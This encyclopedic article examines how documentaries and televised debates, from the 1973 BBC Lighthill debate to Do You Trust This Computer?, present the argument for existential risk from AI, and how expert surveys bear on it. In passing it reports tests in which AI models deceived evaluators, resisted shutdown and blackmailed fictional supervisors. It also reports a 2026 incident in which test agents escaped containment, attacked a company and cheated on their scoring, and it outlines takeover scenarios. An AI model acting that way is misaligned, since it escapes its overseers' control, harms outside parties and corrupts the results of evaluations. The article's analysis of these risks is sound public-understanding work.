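# AI existential risk in documentaries and televised debates

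## What these programmes argue about and how their effect can be measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Since the 1970s, broadcasters, filmmakers and debate organisers have presented general audiences with claims about machines that match or overtake people, and those claims have come to include extinction. In September 2026 the subject was in the news almost daily. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) set out to explain his warning to readers new to the subject.

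### The argument and where sceptics object

The usual argument has four steps. The first is that AI systems become more capable than people, eventually reaching superintelligence, which means outperforming people at practically every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns against building such systems, hold that AI progress need not stop at the human level, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the fastest version, AI systems design their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. Critics reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that limited computing power or slow physical experiments may hold back progress. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries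 Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects these objections. Some researchers also doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence. When the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, 69.6 percent thought that superintelligence still needs a technical breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* The sample is small, and a quarter of those questioned thought that AI could already improve itself with minimal human help.

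The second step concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can do this reliably, because developers grow a neural network through training and cannot inspect what it will aim at. On stage at Harvard in March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin raised the main objection with Soares, which is that large language models learn from human writing and so may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the exchange. The usual answer is that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

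Another dispute is over whether AI systems would resist correction. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it achieves nothing while it is off. Those who find this convincing cite controlled tests in which AI models deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, puts these tests at the centre of their case. Critics object that researchers staged the tests, sometimes with fictional supervisors for the model to blackmail, and that behaviour in a contrived scenario may be a poor guide to ordinary use. That objection has been somewhat weaker since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*,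 investigators concluded that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat on it. The containment failure was real, but cheating on a test falls short of resisting shutdown.

In the last step, people lose control of the system and can no longer correct or stop it. This could happen suddenly or by delegation. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that society hands over more power as AI automates more of the economy. Many sceptics object most strongly to the claim that extinction would follow. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. The means are also disputed. Thomas Larsen of the AI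 Futures Project suggested in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. His objection applies to extinction but has less force against a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

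Small disagreements about each step in a chain can produce large differences in the overall probability. If someone gives each of the four steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous one has happened, the overall probability is about 6 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is about 41 percent. This is one reason people who agree on most of the facts can state very different values of p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some writers reject the single chain. They argue that many separate paths lead to catastrophe, so blocking one of them (the virus, say) leaves the others open, an argument that *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* also summarises.

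### Judging a claim that has no footage

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so a film or debate about the risk cannot show one the way a documentary about earthquakes can show an earthquake. It can present only arguments, analogies, lesser incidents and witnesses, and the audience has to decide whether the reasoning holds and whom to trust.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks this takes the claim outside science. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her criticism seems right about the final outcome, since no observation before the deadline could refute a forecast of extinction. It applies less to the earlier steps, because researchers already test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

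Experts interviewed in these programmes admit that they have little basis for their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". University researchers are often warier of such forecasts than people in AI safety organisations. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a meeting of both groups, attributes this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. It adds that researchers now struggle to name a task that AI certainly won't be able to do soon.

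Stated probabilities often differ in their time frames and conditions, so viewers who hear only the percentages cannot compare them directly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

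### How researchers divide

The figure that speakers quote most comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. In answer to one wording of the question about risk, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

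AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the next edition. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results.

| | Answers from autumn 2023 | Answers from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
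| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on wording | 51%, three wordings pooled |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The safer reading is that concern rose modestly. The median doubled, but the mean barely moved. On one of the 2023 wordings, more than half of respondents had already given at least 10 percent, so a change of wording was enough that year to raise the median to that level.

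Both editions have limits that their makers acknowledge. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled forecasters. For the newer edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked the 2023 edition for how it framed the question. AI Impacts varies its wordings to check for such effects, but respondents must still give a number in every version, and some researchers think no number is justified. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, others called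 it low, and a third group said too little is known for any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

The word "catastrophe" also needs checking whenever a programme cites experts. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction.

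### Four formats and what each asks of a speaker

In a formal debate, one side supports a motion and the other opposes it. The audience votes before and after, and the organisers usually decide the winner by the swing, which is the change in the motion's share of support. Speakers therefore have to persuade people who began undecided or opposed to their side, and the wording of the motion affects how hard that is. If the motion is only that AI poses an existential threat, the supporting side may need to show only a small probability, while the opponents have to argue that the threat is negligible, which is a stronger claim than some of them might make elsewhere.

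The director controls an authored documentary. Speakers may give hours of interviews, from which an editor keeps a few minutes, places them next to clips of people the speakers have never met, and adds music and pictures, so speakers need to use sentences that make sense on their own. Ninety minutes is long enough to lay out all four steps of the argument, but nobody on screen can respond unless the director arranges it. Some films also have an impact campaign of organised screenings, partnerships and calls to action, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the film from that of the discussion afterwards.

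A news interview lasts minutes, and the presenter usually plays the sceptic. Guests have time for a claim, a number and perhaps one reason, and they drop qualifications first. On *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), broadcast by Washington State's public affairs channel TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI cited the AI Impacts survey as showing a median estimate of around a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered disempowerment, which people might survive.

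A long studio panel brings together several guests and a moderator for about an hour. Speakers must answer people who know the subject and keep track of their argument through interruptions. They can explain their reasoning step by step, and a careless claim is more likely to be corrected than in a short interview. Because no vote is held at the end, a panel's effect on its audience is seldom measured.

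All four formats can produce false balance, which means giving two positions equal time in a way that misstates how experts or evidence are divided. The standard example is a debate between one climate scientist and one denier. Experts are divided on AI risk, so inviting two opposing guests is not wrong in itself, but it can leave out people with mixed views. In the 2023 survey, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Roughly a third of the whole sample held both views, and a debate between a guest who predicts doom and one who dismisses the risk does not represent them. The team behind another survey of AI researchers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field (Tech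 Brew, 2025).

Opponents in a debate may be talking about different risks. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls fears of an AI takeover overblown, but he thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger because AI will filter the information people receive. Presenting him as the "no risk" guest would misrepresent him. Broadcasters in the United Kingdom must treat controversial matters of public policy with due impartiality across a programme or series, so one alarming interview can be acceptable if other views get a proper hearing elsewhere in the series.

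### What "public understanding" can mean

Makers of these programmes often say they want to raise public understanding, which can mean at least four things. A person may have heard the claim that AI poses an existential risk, believe it, be able to explain it, or rank it as a priority. A programme can change one of these without changing the others.

The Harvard survey measured some of these effects separately. Kestin and Soares asked attendees how much they had heard about the argument before that day, what probability they gave to extinction or disempowerment, how confident they were, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. They did not ask anyone to restate the argument. Someone who raised an estimate from 30 to 50 percent because the case was clear could therefore give the same answers as someone who raised it because the speaker seemed sincere. Testing whether people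 can explain a claim requires an open question or a quiz, which is slower to run and harder to score.

Even specialists who believe AI could cause extinction may worry more about other risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. It rightly adds that this does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more, day to day, about something else. In the newer AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought AI-assisted false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

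Expecting something also differs from fearing it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public rated short scenarios about AI. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely and less risky than the public did. A poll that measures only perceived likelihood or only worry would miss half of that result.

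To measure how a programme changes opinions, researchers have to survey viewers before and after it. A matched survey compares each person's two answers, which reveals shifts in opposite directions that cancel out in the totals. It doesn't show whether the changes last, and without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the programme's effect from that of other news.

It is also weak evidence about people who stayed at home. People choose whether to attend, watch or answer, and the resulting bias is called self-selection. Before Soares had spoken, the median attendee in the matched Harvard sample put the risk between 40 and 60 percent, compared with the 5 percent given by AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the gap to who chose to come, though they also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Witnesses select themselves too. In September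 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The testimony may still be accurate, but twelve interviews gathered this way cannot show how common these views are inside the companies.

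## The BBC debate of 1973 on whether machines could match human intelligence

The BBC broadcast the idea of machines overtaking people more than twenty years before its 1973 debate. In May 1951 its Third Programme, a radio channel for serious talks and music, carried a lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, and repeated it that July. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) mainly argued that a computer with enough storage and a suitable program could behave like a brain. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it very hard to tell whether a man or a machine was replying.

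Towards the end, Turing discussed why many people disliked the idea of a thinking machine. It might think more intelligently than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought this danger was much closer. He said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". Turing's often-quoted remark that we should expect the machines to take control comes from another lecture of about the same date, not from *Can Digital Computers Think?*. On the radio he spoke of danger and humiliation but not of extinction, and he left open whether switching off the power would work.

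In January 1952 the Third Programme followed this with *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion among Newman, Turing and two other academics. The 1973 television debate took up the same question, but this time a sceptic led the argument.

### One advocate and three respondents

The debate was part of *Controversy*, a series that the BBC staged with the Royal Institution, a London body known for its public science lectures. According to Cole (2017), the series had 29 programmes between 1971 and 1975, each 50 to 90 minutes long. It was unusual for science television because scientists disagreed with each other face to face and an audience could challenge them.

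Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, was the main speaker. The BBC's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. The three professors who responded were Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh; John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford; and Richard Gregory, a neuropsychologist at Bristol. The chemist Sir George Porter chaired the debate before an invited audience. The programme included film of an existing robot, although the dispute was about machines that nobody had built.

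Accounts differ on the date of the debate. *BBC TV* (2017), by AIAI, the Edinburgh institute that put the recording online at Michie's request, gives June 1973. *The Lighthill Debate on AI*, Best of AI's summary of an online transcript, gives 9 May. McCarthy's outline for the debate is in a computer file dated 22 June, which fits a June debate better, although he may have saved that copy afterwards.

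Lighthill faced three respondents alone, so viewers could easily have concluded that the whole field opposed an outsider. The specialists who had commented on his views in print were more evenly divided. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, quotes Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, as basically agreeing with Lighthill's conclusions, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh as disputing a single point. Neither man was on the panel. The programme gave Lighthill the opening case but no allies to share the replies, which is a form of false balance that works against the sceptic.

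### What Lighthill had told the research council

Lighthill was defending the conclusions of a report he had written for the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted a view from outside the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) called himself a lay person who had spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers.

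James Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading handwriting, translating languages or assembling products. Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between these, and its basic activity was building robots, by which he meant devices or programs that mimic human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving common-sense problems, without doing a useful job. He thought this work was justified only if its results contributed to automation or brain research. Otherwise, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

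Lighthill found respectable achievements in automation and brain research, though far fewer than researchers had hoped for. Speech recognition worked only with tiny vocabularies, and recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". He was much harsher about robots. He concluded that programs succeeded only when their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed as remote as ever.

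The best counterexample at the time was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could converse in English about blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired the program and devoted a postscript to it, but he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the method to fail on any much wider subject.

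Lighthill was partly criticising AI researchers' forecasts. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied in his report that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate about anything later. His television claim was stronger, because calling such machines a mirage implied that they would never exist. He was right about the rest of the 20th century, but his judgement of particular tasks has lasted less well, since computers now routinely transcribe handwriting and ordinary speech.

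### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's one general explanation for the disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". This is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as a problem gets larger.

Chess gives a simple example. Suppose a player always has 30 legal moves. A program that examines every move and every reply must examine 30 × 30 = 900 positions. If it looks *d* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, the number of positions is 30 to the power *d*. The table gives the totals and the time needed to examine them at a million positions per second.

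| Moves ahead | Positions to examine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further ahead in the same time, so Lighthill thought that faster hardware would not rescue the field. He applied the argument well beyond games. The number of ways to combine facts also grows explosively as a machine stores more of them, so a method that works for blocks on a table may fail in a kitchen.

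Programmers avoid the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program ignore most of the possibilities. A chess program looks a few moves ahead and then scores the resulting positions by a formula. Lighthill pointed out that people had written the formula from their own knowledge of chess. He credited the computer with speed and reliability but attributed the intelligence to the programmers. Even with that knowledge, the best programs of 1972 played only as well as good club players.

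Michie accepted the premise. Four months before the debate, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and said that almost their entire craft went into fighting it. He illustrated this with a puzzle of McCarthy's, in which two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. On a large enough board, a program that tries arrangements one by one will never finish. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the task can be shown to be impossible without any search.

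His practical example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. Using its chemical knowledge and one type of measurement, the program reduced these to 22,366, and a second type of measurement left only one. Lighthill had praised the same program in his report as evidence that success came from detailed knowledge of a single subject.

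Lighthill and Michie largely agreed on why programs worked but disagreed about what to infer from it. Lighthill saw the need for human knowledge as a serious setback to the idea of a general machine. Michie saw it as a research problem, namely how a machine could find and use such knowledge for itself. He admitted that nobody had solved this. No existing program could invent the kind of insight that makes the domino puzzle easy, and generalising from examples was the least understood ability of all. Research in 1973 could not settle which of them was right about the longer run.

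### The replies from Michie, McCarthy and Gregory

Michie based his positive case on a list of abilities that an intelligent system should have, such as forming a picture of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and learning from its successes and failures. He argued that guiding the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon was easier for a computer than walking to the tobacconist and back, because simple equations described everything that mattered on the Moon trip and programmers could prepare for all the probable situations. On the way to the shop, a door might be locked or the stairs blocked. Michie wrote that each ability on his list already existed in some experimental system, and that primitive systems combining all of them seemed "not very far off". He treated whether machines could reach near-human ability as a separate question.

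According to Agar, Michie also attacked Lighthill's competence, complaining into the 1980s that he had been unqualified and too hasty, and had consulted too few experts, especially abroad. But Lighthill listed several leading Americans, including McCarthy, among the people he had drawn on. Agar also concludes that Lighthill must have taken his three categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie himself. In a mid-1960s report on British computing research, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

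McCarthy rejected the categories. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) begins by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how people or animals embody them. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead in its own right. Lighthill's scheme had no place for such a science. McCarthy thought he could refute the report by showing that there were real questions about these mechanisms and that experiments could help answer them.

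The outline also lists short retorts for the debate. To explain why researchers spent so much time on chess, McCarthy borrowed a Soviet colleague's remark that chess is the fruit fly of AI, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. Lighthill's report had speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. McCarthy noted that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI.

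McCarthy gave a fuller answer in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), where he wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were by definition devices for reducing it. Lighthill had used an automatic landing system to show that ordinary engineering did better than AI. The system already outperformed human pilots, and the regulator had required a failure rate below one in ten million. Making much the same point as Michie had with his trip to the tobacconist, McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a runway that was guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with no radio and possibly some cows, would require AI.

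McCarthy was weaker on timing. He argued that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, so 25 years without success did not amount to failure. That is reasonable, but he also said he could not see how to set a date after which the lack of master-level chess should count as a disappointment. Critics have little to test without a date, and Heidy Khlaaf makes the same complaint about today's extinction forecasts. McCarthy had, however, bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978.

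He conceded that too many of his colleagues made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining what it taught anyone about intelligence. Some inventors of general methods had published predictions that failed, and he wished they had expressed their hopes more cautiously. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far. In his review, the two sides of the debate appear closer on AI's record over the previous 25 years than the programme's title implied.

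Gregory brought a psychologist's interest in perception to the panel. Lighthill had accepted that psychology benefited most from computer models of the mind, because they helped to show which theories could not be made to work. McCarthy went further in his review, arguing that many psychologists had previously studied only the links between what goes into a mind and what comes out, and that AI had encouraged them to describe the structures in between. Longuet-Higgins's one objection to Lighthill was related. Agar quotes him as saying that Lighthill attached too much importance to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

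### Whether machines were dangerous

The claim that Lighthill defended concerns only the first step of the four-step argument for existential risk, whether machines can become as capable as people. In its listing, the BBC mentioned old predictions that robots would "even outstrip" human beings by 2000 and asked whether "these dreams" were fading, but it did not mention danger. McCarthy's outline has no item on danger either. It comes closest with a remark that humans should perhaps decide which problems are worth solving "for the time being". That looks like an answer to Lighthill, who had written that a problem solver without feelings cannot tell which problems are the right ones. The listing and outline show only what people planned, so someone may still have raised the danger during the debate.

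Michie's article of February 1973 reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field that included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys described earlier gave probabilities for much more specific outcomes, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the poll shows that a large minority of the respondents took the possibility seriously at a time when the best chess programs lost easily to masters.

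Michie also described a working party that met in Italy in June 1972 under the Rockefeller Foundation. Its members imagined computer networks that ran a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and that might later make plans and decisions themselves. People could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. David Krueger described the same route, loss of control by gradual delegation, to the Los Angeles Times in 2026. The working party suggested auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and teaching for users.

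*Controversy* did debate dangers in other programmes. In one, described in the BBC's *Controversy* listing, the biologist Paul Berg argued for suspending certain genetic experiments because an altered bacterium might spread disease or cause cancer. Another, *The benefits of nuclear power outweigh the dangers*, featured the head of British Nuclear Fuels and dealt with worries about reactor accidents and stolen plutonium. Both programmes assumed that the technology worked. In the AI debate, Lighthill argued that the technology would not work, and if he was right there was nothing to fear from it. His opponents were also defending a field whose funding was in doubt, so they had little reason to bring up an AI takeover. Fifty years later, the motion of the Munk Debate was about the threat itself.

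### Whether the broadcast cost British AI its funding

The episode has become a standard warning about inflated hopes. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), for example, discusses the report alongside the current argument over whether AI is a real advance or a financial bubble. Popular accounts often say the episode led to a collapse of British AI funding, and some conflate the report with the broadcast.

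The order of events suggests that the broadcast was not the cause. Flowers was writing to Lighthill by September 1971. Lighthill dated the report July 1972, and Michie had drafted a response by August. In April 1973 the council published the report with the specialists' comments as *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). On 16 May eleven researchers from American institutions, including Nils Nilsson, wrote to Flowers. All of this came before the debate if it took place in June. Even if it took place on the earlier date of 9 May, the council had already had the report for months. *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an introduction to a reprint of the published papers, blames the report for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the funding body.

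Agar also found in Lighthill's papers that the research council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared. The council may have used an outside critic to justify a decision it was already leaning towards. Agar cites an earlier historian, James Fleck, who wrote that the concentration of talent, publicity and research time in AI at Edinburgh had made other departments hostile, because they carried heavy teaching loads. These quarrels could have damaged the university's funding even without a critical report.

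Lighthill believed throughout his career, Agar argues, that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and he judged AI by that standard. This explains why he and McCarthy failed to engage with each other's arguments, since McCarthy was defending a basic science of intelligence, which could not meet that standard. It explains less well why Lighthill was so hard on Michie, who favoured projects with industrial uses and helped to launch a company to sell his department's software. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about this or set it aside.

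Lighthill later denied that he had done any harm. In a letter of November 1982, he claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, and his account fits poorly with a review of British AI research from the previous month, in which Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Large-scale support returned only after 1982, through the Alvey Programme, a national computing research programme.

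The broadcast may still have hardened opinion among officials or put students off the subject. To show that it did, a historian would need decisions made after the summer of 1973 that refer to the programme, or a fall in grants that the report and the trouble at Edinburgh cannot explain. The effect on ordinary viewers is even harder to judge. According to *Science on British Television*, BBC archives often hold short reports on how a panel of viewers responded to a programme. If one exists for this debate, it could show whether people enjoyed it and followed the argument, but not whether Lighthill changed their minds, because that would require a survey taken beforehand.

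## Documentaries up to 2018, with Do You Trust This Computer? as the main case

In March 1978, five years after Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage, the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*. It introduced viewers to the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central circuits on one piece of silicon. The programme mainly warned of mass unemployment in factories and offices, and the narrator ended by complaining about the British government's silence on the subject. A cheap chip could put people out of work by doing one narrow job well, without being able to think.

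Accounts of British computing usually credit the programme with pushing James Callaghan's government to study microelectronics and with helping to inspire the BBC's computer literacy project. If they are right, the programme had a clearer effect than the 1973 debate did, but that effect was on ministers and broadcasters and doesn't show what ordinary viewers came to believe.

*Transcendent Man* (2009), directed by Barry Ptolemy, is a mostly hopeful film about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have merged with far more capable ones, an event he calls the singularity. He also expects medicine to defeat ageing and hopes to recreate his dead father. Ptolemy also interviewed critics. William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford, thought Kurzweil underestimated the complexity of living things. Hugo de Garis, an AI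 researcher, agreed that superhuman machines were coming but predicted that people would kill billions of one another in a war over whether to build them. The film therefore included the prospect of catastrophe, but as an objection to Kurzweil's optimism.

### The witnesses and topics in order

Chris Paine, an American director known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), gave far more time to the dangers in his 78-minute film *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which opened in Los Angeles in April 2018. The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018), a transcript of the cinema version, names 28 speakers, an average of less than three minutes each.

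| Topic, in order | Main witnesses | What they tell viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and medicine | Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; Brian Herman, a hospital doctor; Kurzweil | Automation could prevent most road deaths, read breast scans instantly and help to stop ageing |
| Personal data | John Markoff, a technology journalist; Jerry Kaplan and Michal Kosinski of Stanford | Companies hold detailed profiles of everyone, and the law hardly restrains them |
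| How machines learn | David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project; Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain; Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur; Tim Urban, a blogger | Programs now learn from examples, and one learned to detect cats by watching YouTube |
| Jobs | James Barrat, who wrote a book on AI and the end of the human era; Sean Gourley, head of the AI company Primer | Four million American drivers and seven million data-entry workers will lose their jobs |
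| Surgery, emotions and lifelike robots | Enrique Jacome, a surgeon; Rana el Kaliouby, head of the company Affectiva; Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University | Surgeons forget how to operate without robots, and machines learn to read faces |
| Military drones | Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Peter Singer, a writer on warfare; Christine Fox, a former Pentagon official | Drones that choose their own targets are close, and would be weapons of mass destruction |
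| Superintelligence | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Russell; Barrat | An AI system could destroy humanity without any malice |
| Trust and consciousness | Herman; Hod Lipson of Columbia University; Horvitz | AI today is where aircraft were in 1903 |
| Markets, a chatbot and elections | Kaplan; Justin Wisz, a financial-technology entrepreneur; Hannes Grassegger, a journalist; Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*; Kosinski | Fairly simple algorithms have already disrupted markets, news and voting |
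| Merging with machines | Kurzweil; Shivon Zilis of OpenAI; Musk; Gourley | People must merge with AI or be left behind |

Before the title appears, Selmer Bringsjord, another AI researcher, predicts that machines will "eventually be killing us". Paine then shows the scene from *Terminator 2* in which a robot crushes a human skull. Immediately afterwards, Nolan complains that Hollywood has cried wolf so often that the public no longer pays attention. He has a point, and Paine makes the problem worse by returning to *The Matrix*, *RoboCop* and *Ex Machina* throughout the film.

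### How Paine gets from present harms to extinction

Paine moves from drones to extinction by following the same people from one subject to the other. Russell explains how easily a drone's camera and an AI system could become a weapon that picks its own targets. News clips then report a July 2015 open letter against such weapons. Markoff adds that technologists worried about a threat to human existence have funded a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. Paine films a private dinner there at which Russell warns that AI's present road "heads off a cliff".

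Nobody in *Do You Trust This Computer?* explains how autonomous drones relate to the risk that a superintelligence wipes out humanity. A drone that kills on command does what its owner wants, but a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might be doing something nobody wanted, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not solve the alignment problem.

The witnesses support their forecast of superintelligence mainly with games. A program from DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level, another beat champions at Go, and AI then defeated leading poker players. Urban concludes that once AI masters a skill "it is unstoppable", and Musk calls the approach of superintelligence "very obvious". But games have fixed rules and a clear result, and success in such a closed setting is weak evidence of success in an open one. Michie's comparison between a Moon flight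 and a walk to the tobacconist applies here. The forecast looks stronger today, now that general-purpose models write software and hold conversations, but the film gave viewers in 2018 only a thin argument for it.

The film then gives its clearest account of extinction. Russell imagines giving a machine the goal of curing cancer and then finding that its method conflicts with much else that people care about. Musk compares humanity to an anthill that builders destroy to make way for a road, though they don't hate ants. These examples explain misaligned goals well, but not why the people in charge could not notice the problem and correct it.

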